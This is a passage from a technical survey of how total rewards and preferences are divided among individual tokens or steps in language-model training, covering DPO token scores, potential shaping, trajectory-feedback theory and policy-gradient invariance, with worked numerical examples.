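The convention depends on the reference. If β = 1 and the reference chooses A and B with equal probability at every step, exp(*R*) averages 2 at the prompt, 3 after A and 1 after B. In the response AA, the first A then receives a reward of log(3/2) = 0.405 and the second receives log(4/3) = 0.288.

A different reference also opens with A half the time, but after an A it writes a second A only 10% of the time. With this reference, the average after A falls to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, and the average at the prompt falls to 1.6. The credits in AA become log(2.2/1.6) = 0.318 for the first A and log(4/2.2) = 0.598 for the second.

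| Response | Uniform reference | Reference that rarely repeats A |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.405 + 0.288 = 0.693 | 0.318 + 0.598 = 0.916 |
| AB | 0.405 − 0.405 = 0 | 0.318 − 0.095 = 0.223 |
| BA or BB | −0.693 + 0 = −0.693 | −0.470 + 0 = −0.470 |

Every total has risen by 0.223, so the preferences are unchanged and AA still beats BA 80% of the time. But the more important token in AA is the first A under the uniform reference and the second A under the other. The second A gains credit because the other reference rarely repeats A, so repeating it is a larger improvement over that reference.

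Changing β also changes the credit each token receives, again without changing the preferences. With the uniform reference and a very large β, the credits for the two tokens of AA approach 0.520 and 0.347. As β approaches zero, both credits approach 0, leaving only negative scores of −1.386 for opening with B and −0.693 for writing B after A.

A token with a slightly negative score can still be better than average. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average score at a prefix under the reference is −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative wherever training has changed the probabilities. For the opening token under the uniform reference, the average is −0.144, so any token there that scores between −0.144 and 0 is better than average.

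### Do the scores find errors?

The table suggests when this convention might still be useful. An opening B receives the whole loss under both references, because nothing written after it affects the total. If a wrong number in a calculation also spoils the answer whatever follows, *V* should drop at that number for almost any reference. If a later line could repair the mistake, the size of the drop depends on how often the reference would write that line. This holds for the exact optimum, and a real network trained on a finite set of comparisons may be far from it.

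Rafailov and colleagues tried the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained by DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job negotiation and planted two errors, a higher-level position and a higher salary. The token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, even for the words between them. This early result was encouraging, but they describe the check as qualitative. They knew where the errors were, and a few colour-coded examples don't show how often the method misses errors or flags correct words.

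Two later studies found similar patterns in log ratios that did not compare a model before and after DPO. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, compared a model fine-tuned on demonstrations with its checkpoint from halfway through training. When they changed a multiplier in a correct answer about overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2, the changed digit received a low score and most other tokens kept their scores. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared one model under two prompts, for example one that gave a user's preferred time of day as morning and one that left it blank. The largest gaps in log probability fell on the words that differed between two test statements. These results show that a log ratio can be sharply localised, but the two policies in the prompt experiment differed only in the relevant fact, and neither study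 tested whether preferences between whole responses can produce such localisation.

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample from grade-school mathematics. DPO scores were high for line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but not for important amounts such as "$7" and "$133". This too is only an illustration, and their training experiments are more informative. They built several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter model and the same preference data, then used each to train a 3-billion-parameter model with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. Their own method, Q-RM, takes token scores from a separate network that doesn't also have to generate text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

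| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 66.3 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO token scores | 68.7 | 27.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| Q-RM token scores | 72.2 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 34.5 |

DPO scores helped a little on the easier GSM8K problems. On the harder MATH problems, they had almost no effect with PPO and worsened results with REINFORCE. Yet the DPO model ranked whole GSM8K responses more accurately than Q-RM did. This can happen because ranking accuracy depends only on totals, so every reward function in an equivalence class has the same accuracy, however badly it divides the credit. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing credit differently, because the two models' totals also differ.

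To remove a term from Q-RM that takes a lot of computation, Chen and colleagues assume that the best policy is almost deterministic, with one clearly preferred token at each step. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic but less so for open-ended writing, where many continuations may be equally good.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) suggests that the attention to line breaks might simply reflect too little training. It tracked token scores during DPO and found that only 56% of the tokens with the largest absolute scores early in training were still in that group late in training. Early scores are therefore unreliable. However, a stable ranking may still put the wrong tokens at the top, and checking this would require labelled errors.

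The totals give another reason for doubt. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the DPO log ratio with an ordinary reward model, which computes one score from the network's internal representation of the response. Both kinds learned from the same preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log ratio was usually worse at ranking ordinary test responses and paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, it did as well or better.

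One existing explanation was that log-ratio models have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this by asking models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The log-ratio model ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but generated no correct routes, so the explanation fails. They argue instead that the log ratio depends heavily on the specific tokens in a response, so raising the score of one response may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Although they tested rankings and not the location of errors, their result makes it risky to assume that a score that flags an error in one wording will flag it in another.

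### What token-level methods add

Several newer methods give tokens unequal weights in the DPO loss, which makes the loss depend on how credit is divided among the tokens. With equal weights, the potentials cancel along the response, so only totals matter. In the two-token language, the scores from both references then predict that AA beats BA 80% of the time. If the second token counts half as much as the first, the prediction falls to 77.6% with the scores from the uniform reference and to 74.8% with those from the other reference. Such weights need a justification from outside the comparisons, and the methods differ in the justification they offer.

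Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that shaping makes token rewards non-unique, and adopt the DPO log ratio as a reproducible convention. A small network then sets each token's weight from the size of its score and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. The underlying assumption is that a large score marks an important token, but in AA, changing the reference model moved the larger score from one token to the other. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, but lowered the score on another test, MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9.

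*TLRS-DPO* (2026) interprets the same log ratio differently. It treats a high score in a rejected response as a sign of risk, because the model has become too confident in poor text. When Rafailov and colleagues read the scores as rewards, a high score is credit for the token. Both readings can hold if one describes what the model currently favours and the other what it ought to favour, but then the score alone cannot identify a bad token.

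Token weights can also come from a language model's attention. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) has the model judge the two responses, and weights each token by the attention it receives when the model produces its verdict. This assumes that attention reveals what the verdict depended on. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach, dividing a reward model's score among the tokens in non-negative shares that sum to 1.

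Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAW-PO* that a rejected answer often contains correct arithmetic, which DPO penalises along with the mistake. For each rejected token, they compute the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make that token more likely. If this direction agrees with the one that favours chosen responses, they reduce the token's penalty. In effect, they assume that a token is not at fault if penalising it would interfere with learning the preferred behaviour. This rule is sensible for training, but it only measures interference between updates. Penalising a token could interfere very little even if that token was not the reason for the judge's choice.

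The method improved on DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks. It also kept improving at low values of β, where DPO deteriorated sharply. The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it softens the penalty on all rejected tokens as well as redistributing it. The gain alone does not show how much each of these effects contributed.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger assumption by applying the preference label at every position. It compares each token of the chosen response, given its own prefix, with the token at the same position in the rejected response, and corrects for the difference between the two prefixes. If judges had made all these comparisons, the data would contain much more information about individual tokens, but they made only one comparison, between the two whole responses.

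The Bradley–Terry model for whole responses also does not imply a Bradley–Terry model for tokens. In one version of the method, a token's score is the expected total if the reference generates the rest. With the uniform reference, this score is 1.040 for an opening A and 0 for an opening B, so the token-level model predicts that A wins 73.9% of the time. If both responses come from the reference, the one that opens with A wins 73.3% of the time. The difference is small here, but it shows that the token-level model is an additional assumption.

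Another approach changes the pairs of responses being compared. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the undesired parts of a rejected response, with the chosen one as a guide, and then gives extra emphasis to the tokens that differ. If two responses differ only in their last token, the comparison determines the difference between the two tokens' rewards, because both follow the same prefix and Φ cancels. If the edit is in the middle, the later words follow different prefixes even when they are identical, so attributing the whole preference to the edit requires assuming that those words earn the same rewards in both versions. This assumption can fail. For example, if the edit changes a salary from $50,000 to $250,000, a later sentence that calls the pay modest may be reasonable in the first version but not in the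 second.

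## Assumptions about sequences that make step rewards recoverable

Even if a grader scored every possible response, one number would remain undetermined at each unfinished prefix, because each prefix has its own rewards. Step rewards are easier to recover when different sequences share unknowns, usually by assuming that the same action in the same state earns the same reward wherever it recurs.

The extreme case for text is a token reward that ignores position and context. If a grader scores aab at 5 and abb at 4, then

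2*a* + *b* = 5 and *a* + 2*b* = 4

so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. If rewards depended on the prefix, these two responses would involve five unknowns, with only the opening a in common, and the two scores would leave three numbers free. Potential shaping cannot alter position-free rewards, because all prefixes count as one state and Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) is always zero.

We learn less from comparisons. The totals of two responses of equal length differ by *a* − *b* for each extra a. If judges prefer aab to abb 73% of the time, then *a* − *b* = 1, but adding the same constant to both rewards leaves this difference unchanged. The constant matters when a model is trained on the rewards. If they are 12 and 11, the model gets a higher total by writing longer responses, but if they are −8 and −9, it does best by writing as little as possible. Comparing responses of different lengths determines the constant.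 If judges prefer aab to ab 88% of the time, the extra a is worth 2 points.

### When context matters after all

If the grader also adds 3 points whenever two *a*s are adjacent, the scores become 8 for *aab* and 4 for *abb*. The position-free fit then gives *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, which matches both scores exactly but doubles the credit for *a* and reduces the credit for *b* to zero.

A third response, aba, exposes the error, because the fit predicts 8 but the grader gives 5. Any position-free model must score aab and aba equally because they contain the same tokens, so reordering a response directly tests the assumption. If the model also has a column for the pair aa, the three scores determine all three unknowns: 2 for a, 1 for b and 3 for the pair.

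This repair adds many unknowns. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ordered pairs, most of which will be rare or absent in any dataset. The more context a state includes, the fewer unknowns different sequences share. When the state is the full prefix, sequences share unknowns only where they begin with the same tokens.

### Least squares on visit counts

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) applies the shared-reward assumption to reinforcement learning. The learner acts in an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, in episodes of *H* steps. After each episode, it observes the state–action pairs it visited, in order, and the sum of their rewards. The number of unknown rewards is *SA*, regardless of how many sequences are possible.

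Each episode supplies one row of visit counts. Write *D* for the table of these rows and *V* for the list of totals. The estimate is

*r̂* = (*D*ᵀ*D* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *D*ᵀ*V*

which is ridge regression with the visit counts as inputs. Efroni and colleagues' algorithms set λ to *H*. With λ = 3 and the original scores for aab and abb, the formula gives 1.25 for a and 1 for b. After 100 scores of each response it gives 1.98 and 1.01.

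Their guarantee bounds the estimation error *e* = *r̂* − *r*. With high probability, after any number *k* of episodes,

*e*ᵀ(*D*ᵀ*D* + λ*I*)*e* ≤ *l*ₖ², where *l*ₖ = √(¼ *SAH* log(10(1 + *kH*²/λ)/δ)) + √(λ*SA*)

and δ sets the permitted chance of failure. The left side contains the sum of the squared errors in the *k* fitted totals. Since *l*ₖ² grows only logarithmically with *k*, the average squared error in a total tends to zero. The bound does not promise the same for each reward: by the row-space rule, with visit counts as the rows, some rewards may remain undetermined.

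The learner can reduce such gaps because it chooses its own actions. One of the algorithms favours policies with visit counts that past data cover poorly. When the learner knows how actions change the state, its total shortfall against the best policy over *K* episodes is at most about *SAH*√*K*, so the average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√*K*. This version requires a computation that is intractable in general. A version that adds random noise to the estimated rewards is practical and also works when the learner must learn the transitions, but its bound is larger.

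In either version, the learner must recognise when a state recurs, and the state must contain everything that affects the reward. The reordering test still applies, since episodes with the same visit counts in a different order should have the same average total.

### Scoring an episode in pieces

A grader can also label parts of an episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode into *m* equal segments and studied how much the extra labels help. When each label is the sum of the segment's rewards plus noise, the extra labels help very little, and the best achievable shortfall does not depend on *m*, up to logarithmic factors. This noise arises independently at each step, so a shorter segment has a smaller total but also less noise.

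When graders give only a thumbs up or down, large totals are hard to tell apart. Du and colleagues model the chance of a thumbs up as a logistic function of the segment's total. Under this model, segments with totals of 10 and 9 get a thumbs up 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, so a grader would have to label a great many segments to reveal the difference. Totals of 2 and 1 are easy to tell apart because the chances are 88% and 73%.

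Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to rewards that are weighted sums of *d* known features. All states' rewards then depend on the same *d* unknown weights, even if no state ever recurs. For binary labels, the unavoidable shortfall contains the factor exp(*Hr*ₘₐₓ/2*m*)√*m*, where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible step reward. If *Hr*ₘₐₓ is 10, this factor is about 148 with one label per episode and about 6 with five. Letting the algorithm place the segment boundaries based on what happened in the episode changed their bound only by logarithmic factors, and equal segments gave the best guarantee.

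### Policy values without step rewards

Someone who wants a good policy may not need the step rewards. For example, a junction might have two routes in, x and y, and two routes out, u and v. If the totals are 5 for xu, 4 for xv and 3 for yu, the total for yv must be 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, although nobody has scored it. The four step rewards remain unknown, because (3, 1, 2, 1) and (0, −2, 5, 4), in the order x, y, u, v, both fit every total.

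Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a general version of this for a fixed dataset. A policy π_off collected *N* sequences of *H* steps, each with its total reward. The learner has a finite class 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and picks the candidate *r̂* whose totals have the smallest squared error. Write *J*(π) for the true expected return of a policy π and *J*_r̂(π) for its expected return under *r̂*. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

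|*J*_r̂(π) − *J*(π)| ≲ *H*^(3/2) √(*C*_sa(π, π_off) log(|𝓡|/δ) / *N*)

where ≲ leaves out a constant and true totals lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient *C*_sa measures coverage, meaning how well the collected data include the situations that π would meet. For each state–action pair at each step, divide the probability that π reaches it by the probability that π_off does; *C*_sa is the largest of these ratios.

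A cruder argument would use *C*_traj, the largest such ratio for whole sequences, which can be much larger than *C*_sa. Suppose there are 20 steps with two actions each, and the state records only the step number. If π_off chooses at random and π always takes the first action, *C*_sa is 2 and *C*_traj is 2²⁰, or about a million.

The junction shows why coverage of single steps can be enough. When many sequences pass through one state, a fitted reward function can get all their totals right only if its accumulated error on reaching that state is the same by every route, because the same continuation has to cancel the error for all of them. With unlimited data and full coverage, the error therefore has the form of potential shaping and cancels along any new sequence built from the covered steps. Jia and colleagues prove a finite-data version in which the mean squared error of the totals grows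 by at most a factor of about *H*³*C*_sa when the policy changes.

The same argument explains why the theorem doesn't recover step rewards. Jia and colleagues note that large errors with opposite signs can cancel within a sequence. Someone who used the fitted rewards to judge which step helped could therefore be badly wrong, even if every policy's value were correct.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, without step labels, about *H*⁴*C*_sa/ε² scored sequences are enough to get within ε of the best policy, up to logarithmic factors, when step rewards are between 0 and 1. Some problems require *H*⁴/ε², whereas the known lower bound when the learner sees every step's reward is *H*³/ε². The extra factor of *H* appears even in a chain with one state per step and two actions, so neither exploration nor unknown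 transitions can be the cause.

This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues, who found that finer sums barely help. Noise probably explains the difference. Ren and Xie allow any unbiased label between 0 and *H*, which can have a standard deviation as large as *H*/2. A sum of independent step rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most √*H*/2. For 100 steps, these limits are 50 and 5.

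Both offline results extend to preferences between whole sequences. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, but it does not affect which policy is best. With preferences, the error bound of Jia and colleagues includes a factor of *e* to the power of twice the largest return, for the same reason that a thumbs up is uninformative about very good segments.

### When the state is the whole text

The theorem's advantage depends on sequences reaching the same state after they diverge, which never happens in a language model whose state is the full prefix. The last state and last token together contain the entire response, so the probability of reaching that pair is the probability of writing that response. *C*_sa therefore equals *C*_traj. In the 20-step example, *C*_sa rises from 2 to about a million when the state records the earlier actions.

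Small changes to a policy can make the probability ratio for a whole response enormous. If a new policy gives each token of a 1,000-token response 1.1 times its old probability, the ratio for the response is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹. A bound that contains this number is too loose to guarantee anything. Learning may still succeed, since a network may generalise in ways the bound ignores, but the bound wouldn't explain why.

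Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO, writing that state-action coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level" coverage for token-level language models. They suggest applications such as robotics, where the state can be a physical configuration instead of a history. In their abstract, they make a broader claim, attributing any observed gap between outcome and process supervision to limitations of algorithms rather than to a lack of statistical information. The theorem does not support that conclusion for text when the states are full prefixes.

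One of two possible ways out is to restrict the reward functions. Ren and Xie keep the same coverage coefficient for simplicity, but note that one could instead measure coverage only through the functions the learner is considering. If token rewards are position-free, for example, the old responses only need to determine the credit of each token in a new response, even if none of them closely matches it. Liu and colleagues' weighted features restrict rewards in a similar way, but their guarantees also assume that the same features determine the transitions. When every prefix–token pair leads to a different next prefix, this assumption requires at least as many features as there are pairs.

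The other way is to merge states. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" as the same state because they have the same mathematical content. If merging leaves a modest number of states, coverage can be good for sequences of any length. When π_off reaches every merged state–action pair at least 1% of the time at its step, *C*_sa cannot exceed 100. Jia and colleagues' theorem requires the reward and the probability of each next merged state to depend only on the merged state and the action. One can test part of this by continuing two differently worded prefixes from the same merged state many times and comparing how often each reaches a right answer.

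Emadi places his setting outside the regime of Jia and colleagues because coverage in his setting worsens exponentially with sequence length. When several paths merge into the same state, the final result is less informative about which path the sequence took, and he proves that the signal from an early step can fade by a constant factor per step. In one example, a 50-stage semiconductor process has 10,000 test wafers and an initial signal strength of 0.2. If each stage retains 85% of the signal, final tests can evaluate steps up to about 47 stages back, the value of t at which 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.85ᵗ falls to 1. If each stage retains 90%, the limit is 72 stages. Beyond the limit, an early step's effect may still be identifiable in principle, but measuring it takes exponentially more wafers.

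### When one mistake spoils the total

All of these guarantees for sums fail if the label records whether every step succeeded. If a task has 20 steps, each with one right action and one wrong one, and only a perfect run earns a 1, random actions will earn it about once in a million attempts. Every other run gets the same 0. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need a number of sequences proportional to 2ᴴ in such a task, even though *C*_sa is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 sequences before the expected shortfall can drop below ⅛.

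The paper also defines a coefficient, κ, that measures how well totals determine the step rewards. Each pair of candidate reward functions has a ratio: the sum of the mean squared differences between their rewards at each step, divided by the mean squared difference between their totals. κ is the largest such ratio over all pairs. In a regression version of the problem, the squared error of the estimated step rewards is at most proportional to κ/*N*, up to a logarithmic factor.

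In the earlier examples, κ ranges from 1 to infinity. It is 1 at any length for position-free rewards on tokens drawn independently from one distribution. It is infinite for the junction, because two different sets of rewards give identical totals. In the all-or-nothing task it is at least *H*2ᴴ⁻¹, or about 10 million for 20 steps. The step rewards in that task are identifiable, but hardly anyone could collect enough data to estimate them.

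Long arguments may resemble the all-or-nothing task more than the sum. Emadi points out that a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step averages 99 correct steps, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. A reward model that adds up step scores would give nearly full marks to an argument with one fatal error. Scoring solutions with one, two and three deliberate errors would show whether the penalties add up or the first error causes most of the drop in score.

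### Learning by trying things out

A learner that collects its own data can look for sequences that distinguish rival explanations. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work with outcome labels alone. Its algorithm needs about *C*_cov*dH*³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy, where *d* measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions, and *C*_cov is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data distribution against all the policies under consideration. The candidates must include the true functions, or good approximations to them, and be able to represent the intermediate quantities the algorithm computes.

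The learner can't simply fit a reward model first and then act on it. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, where only the second choice matters and two reward models are possible:

| Reward model | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both models predict a total of 0.39 for action 2. A learner that has tried only action 2 may therefore adopt the false model, under which action 2 is the best choice. It then never tries action 1, which would reveal the error, and loses 0.01 in every episode. Their algorithm chooses rewards and values together and leans toward the most promising combination that fits the data. The true model predicts 0.40 for action 1, so the learner tries it and sees a total that is inconsistent with the false model.

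For some problems, however, outcome labels require exponentially more data than step labels. Chen and colleagues construct one with only two steps. A hidden unit vector *v* has *d* dimensions, and the learner's first action is to choose a vector *a* from a large set that includes *v*. The vectors in the set are far enough apart that the inner product ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ is at most *b* unless *a* = *v*. With ReLU(*z*) equal to *z* when positive and 0 otherwise, the rewards are

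first step: ⅓[ReLU(⟨*a*, *v*⟩ − *b*) + ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ + 1]

second step: ⅓[1 − ⟨*a*, *v*⟩]

total: ⅔ + ⅓ReLU(⟨*a*, *v*⟩ − *b*)

The second reward shows how close the guess was to *v*. A learner that sees it can work out *v* from about *d*²/ε² episodes. The term ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ cancels in the total, so every wrong guess has the same expected total of ⅔, and only *v* does better, with 7/9 when *b* = ⅔. A learner that sees only the total has to search the set more or less one vector at a time. For *d* = 100, the construction allows about 640 million vectors.

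This doesn't contradict the positive result, because *C*_cov is also very large here. Each first action leads to its own state, and no data distribution can cover all those states well. Similarly, if policies can write any of the 2²⁰ responses of 20 tokens in a two-token language, any data distribution gives some response a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, so *C*_cov is at least 2²⁰. In the hidden-vector problem, unlimited totals would identify *v* and therefore each step's reward, but a learner with a realistic number of totals would not find it.

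### Rewards for stretches of text

Another way to reduce the unknowns is to credit phrases instead of tokens. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) start a new segment wherever the language model is unusually uncertain about the next token, assuming that tokens inside a meaningful phrase are easier to predict than the first token of a new phrase. A reward model scores each segment, and training adjusts the scores so that their average over a response predicts which response people preferred. Nobody labels the segments, unlike in Du and colleagues' setting.

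Dividing each segment's reward evenly among its tokens fixes the split within the segment by assumption. If a 200-token response has 20 segments and a known total reward, this reduces the number of free credits from 199 to 19. Those 19 remain free because potential shaping can still move reward between segments.

Averaging the segment rewards is a further assumption. Yin and colleagues chose it after looking at examples in their data, and they say that other datasets may need a different rule. Adding a constant to every segment reward doesn't change how the averages of two responses compare, even if their lengths differ. But the later training stage maximises the sum of the segment rewards, so the same constant would favour longer or shorter responses. Before that stage, they subtract a typical reward for each relative position in the response, which fixes the constant by convention. The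 method was competitive with whole-response and token-level rewards on benchmarks, but this can't show that the segment credits are right. People could check the credits by comparing two versions of a response that differ only in the last segment.

### Few rewarded steps, or few relevant causes

Sparse decomposition assumes that only a few steps earn any reward. Suppose a sequence with steps A and B scores 3, and so does one with steps B and C. The possible credits for A, B and C are (3 − *t*, *t*, 3 − *t*). The minimum-norm fit is (1, 2, 1), but only (0, 3, 0) gives credit to a single step. In general, if an assignment with *k* nonzero credits fits the scores, no other assignment with *k* or fewer does, provided that every nonzero change that preserves the scores alters more than 2*k* credits. In this example, the only such change, up to scale, is (1, −1, 1), which alters three. If A and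 B always occur together, moving credit between them preserves the scores and alters only two credits, so the sparsity assumption doesn't determine which of them earned the reward.

It can also fail for prefix-dependent rewards. In the two-token language, where AA scores 1.386, AB scores 0.693 and the rest score 0, let *x* be the reward for opening with A. The reward for the second token is then 1.386 − *x* in AA and 0.693 − *x* in AB. Setting *x* to 0, 0.693 or 1.386 leaves two nonzero rewards in each case, so the three solutions tie. Minimising the sum of absolute rewards, a common substitute for counting them, gives *x* = 0.693. This solution is unique only because the method adds a preference for small rewards. The assumption could be tested by scoring a component to which the sparse fit assigns zero reward, such as A alone in the three-component example.

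Causal decomposition restricts which features of a state can affect its reward. Suppose an agent's state records which of 100 floor tiles it stands on and whether it holds a key. If only the key matters for the reward at a door, the 200 combinations of tile and key reduce to two, and sequences that crossed different tiles share the same unknowns. The totals then determine the rewards uniquely if they separate the merged states and actions. Past data may not show which features to leave out, since the agent might cross the same tile before every key pickup. Moving the agent to a different tile and changing nothing else tests the assumption, because the average total should stay the same if the tile doesn't matter.

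### The same rewards in another environment

Changing what follows an action can separate rewards that always occurred together. Suppose an assistant can contact a travel company by phone or email. At one branch, calls go to desk M and emails go to desk N, and the total rewards are 5 and 3. These two totals leave two of the four rewards (phone, email, M and N) undetermined. A second branch sends calls to N and emails to M, and both totals are 4. If the rewards are the same at both branches, phone is worth 1 more than email, and M is worth 1 more than N. The only change to the rewards that would keep all four totals the same is adding a constant to both contact methods and subtracting it from both desks.

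The four totals also provide a partial test. Each branch uses every contact method and every desk once, so its two totals must have the same sum, in this case 8. A different sum at the second branch would show that some reward had changed. Text generation offers no such variation, because adding a token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, but an agent's tool results can vary, since the same search query may return different pages.

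Totals at different discount rates can recover step rewards in a similar way. If two steps have an undiscounted total of 5, and a total of 4 when the second step counts half, the rewards must be 3 and 2. A sequence of *n* steps needs totals at *n* different rates. The calculation assumes that the rewards stay fixed when the discount rate changes. A total at a further rate tests this assumption. In this example, the total at 0.8 should be 4.6. Rates that are close together give poor estimates. With rates of 1 and 0.9, independent errors of 0.1 in the two totals become an error of about 1.4 in the second reward. For a written answer, it is also unclear what a second discount rate would mean, since readers do not normally value a sentence less because it comes later.

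## What training does with credit that the reward leaves open

Policy-gradient algorithms update a model's parameters directly from scored responses, without having to recover the token rewards first. If the calculation is exact, how a response's total reward is divided among its tokens doesn't affect the result. Practical training departs from the exact calculation in several ways, which can make the division matter.

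Write *G*ₜ for the sum of the rewards from token *t* to the end of the response. The *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the expected return *J* fastest, is

∇*J* = E[Σₜ *G*ₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Here ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token *a*ₜ more likely after the prefix *s*ₜ. A training step samples responses, weights each token's direction by the reward that followed, and moves the parameters along the average.

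If the only reward comes at the end, *G*ₜ equals the response's score at every token, so all tokens in the response get the same weight. Averaging over responses makes the weights more specific to each token. Suppose that in the two-token language BA scores 1, the other three responses score 0, and the policy picks A or B with equal probability at each step. In a single BA, both tokens get a weight of 1. Over many responses, the weight averages 0.5 for an opening B and 0 for an opening A. Their advantages, 0.25 and −0.25, also differ by 0.5.

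GRPO works this way without a *critic*, the separate network that many older algorithms use to estimate values. The full version also divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so every token in a successful attempt gets +1 instead of +0.5, and every token in a failed attempt gets −1 instead of −0.5. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

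### Why potential shaping drops out

Potential shaping adds Φ(*sa*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for adding token *a* to prefix *s*. From token *t* to the end, the potentials of all the later prefixes cancel, and a complete response has a potential of zero. The token's new weight is therefore

*G*′ₜ = *G*ₜ − Φ(*s*ₜ)

The extra term depends only on the prefix, so it is the same whichever token comes next. Its average effect over the possible next tokens is

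−Φ(*s*) Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*) = −Φ(*s*) Σₐ ∇π(*a* | *s*) = −Φ(*s*) ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because π∇log π = ∇π. The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters, so making one token more likely must make others less likely.

When the state is the full prefix, any two ways of dividing the same totals differ by potential shaping, which has one free number for each unfinished prefix. These numbers don't affect the expected update, so it is the same for every division.

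### When the division matters again

The proof requires each token to be credited with its own reward plus all later reward. If a token is credited only with its own reward, Φ(*sa*) stays in its weight, and this term varies with the choice of token. In the example where only BA scores 1, putting all the reward on the last token and then setting Φ(A) = 1 gives an opening A a reward of 1 and subtracts 1 from the reward of whichever token follows it. An opening A is still credited with 1 − 1 = 0 if later reward counts, but with 1 if only its own reward counts. In the second case an opening B is credited with 0, so training would lead the model to open with A and score 0 every time.

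Clipping can also break the invariance. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and it limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Write ρ for the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch, and *Â* for its credit. The token's contribution to the objective is

min(ρ*Â*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Â*)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. If the upper limit is 1.28 and the ratio has reached 1.3, a token with a credit of 0.5 has a gradient of zero. If shaping lowers its credit to −0.5, the token gets a full push downwards. Subtracting the same number from every possible next token therefore no longer averages to zero.

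With a finite number of samples, shaping changes the noise even when it leaves the average alone. Suppose a policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and A earns 1 while B earns 0. Each sample then gives a gradient of 0.5 or 0 for A's logit, the network's raw score for A before it converts scores to probabilities. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the gradients to 5.5 and −5, which keeps the mean at 0.25 but raises the standard deviation to 5.25. It would then take 44,100 samples to match the precision that 100 gave before. Subtracting 0.5 from both original rewards instead gives exactly 0.25 every time. A well-chosen potential can therefore make learning much faster without changing what the model should learn.

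### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

A value function is a natural choice of potential. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy μ is a valid step reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest expected total advantage also has the highest expected return. For every policy π,

*J*_A(π) = *J*(π) − *J*(μ)

where *J*_A(π) is the expected sum of μ's advantages along the responses that π writes. When each action leads to a single next state, the advantage is

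*A*^μ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*^μ(*sa*) − *V*^μ(*s*)

which is potential shaping with Φ = *V*^μ, so the values cancel and leave only the constant *J*(μ).

A *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking an action and then following μ. It equals *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*^μ(*sa*), without the subtraction, so the values don't cancel when someone adds up Q-values along a sequence. An early state with a high value can then count more than once.

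In a two-step example from Jia and colleagues, the first move is left or right and earns nothing. Going left leads to a state where the next action earns 1 or 0, and going right leads to a state where it earns ⅔ or ½. The policy μ goes left and would choose the worse action in either state.

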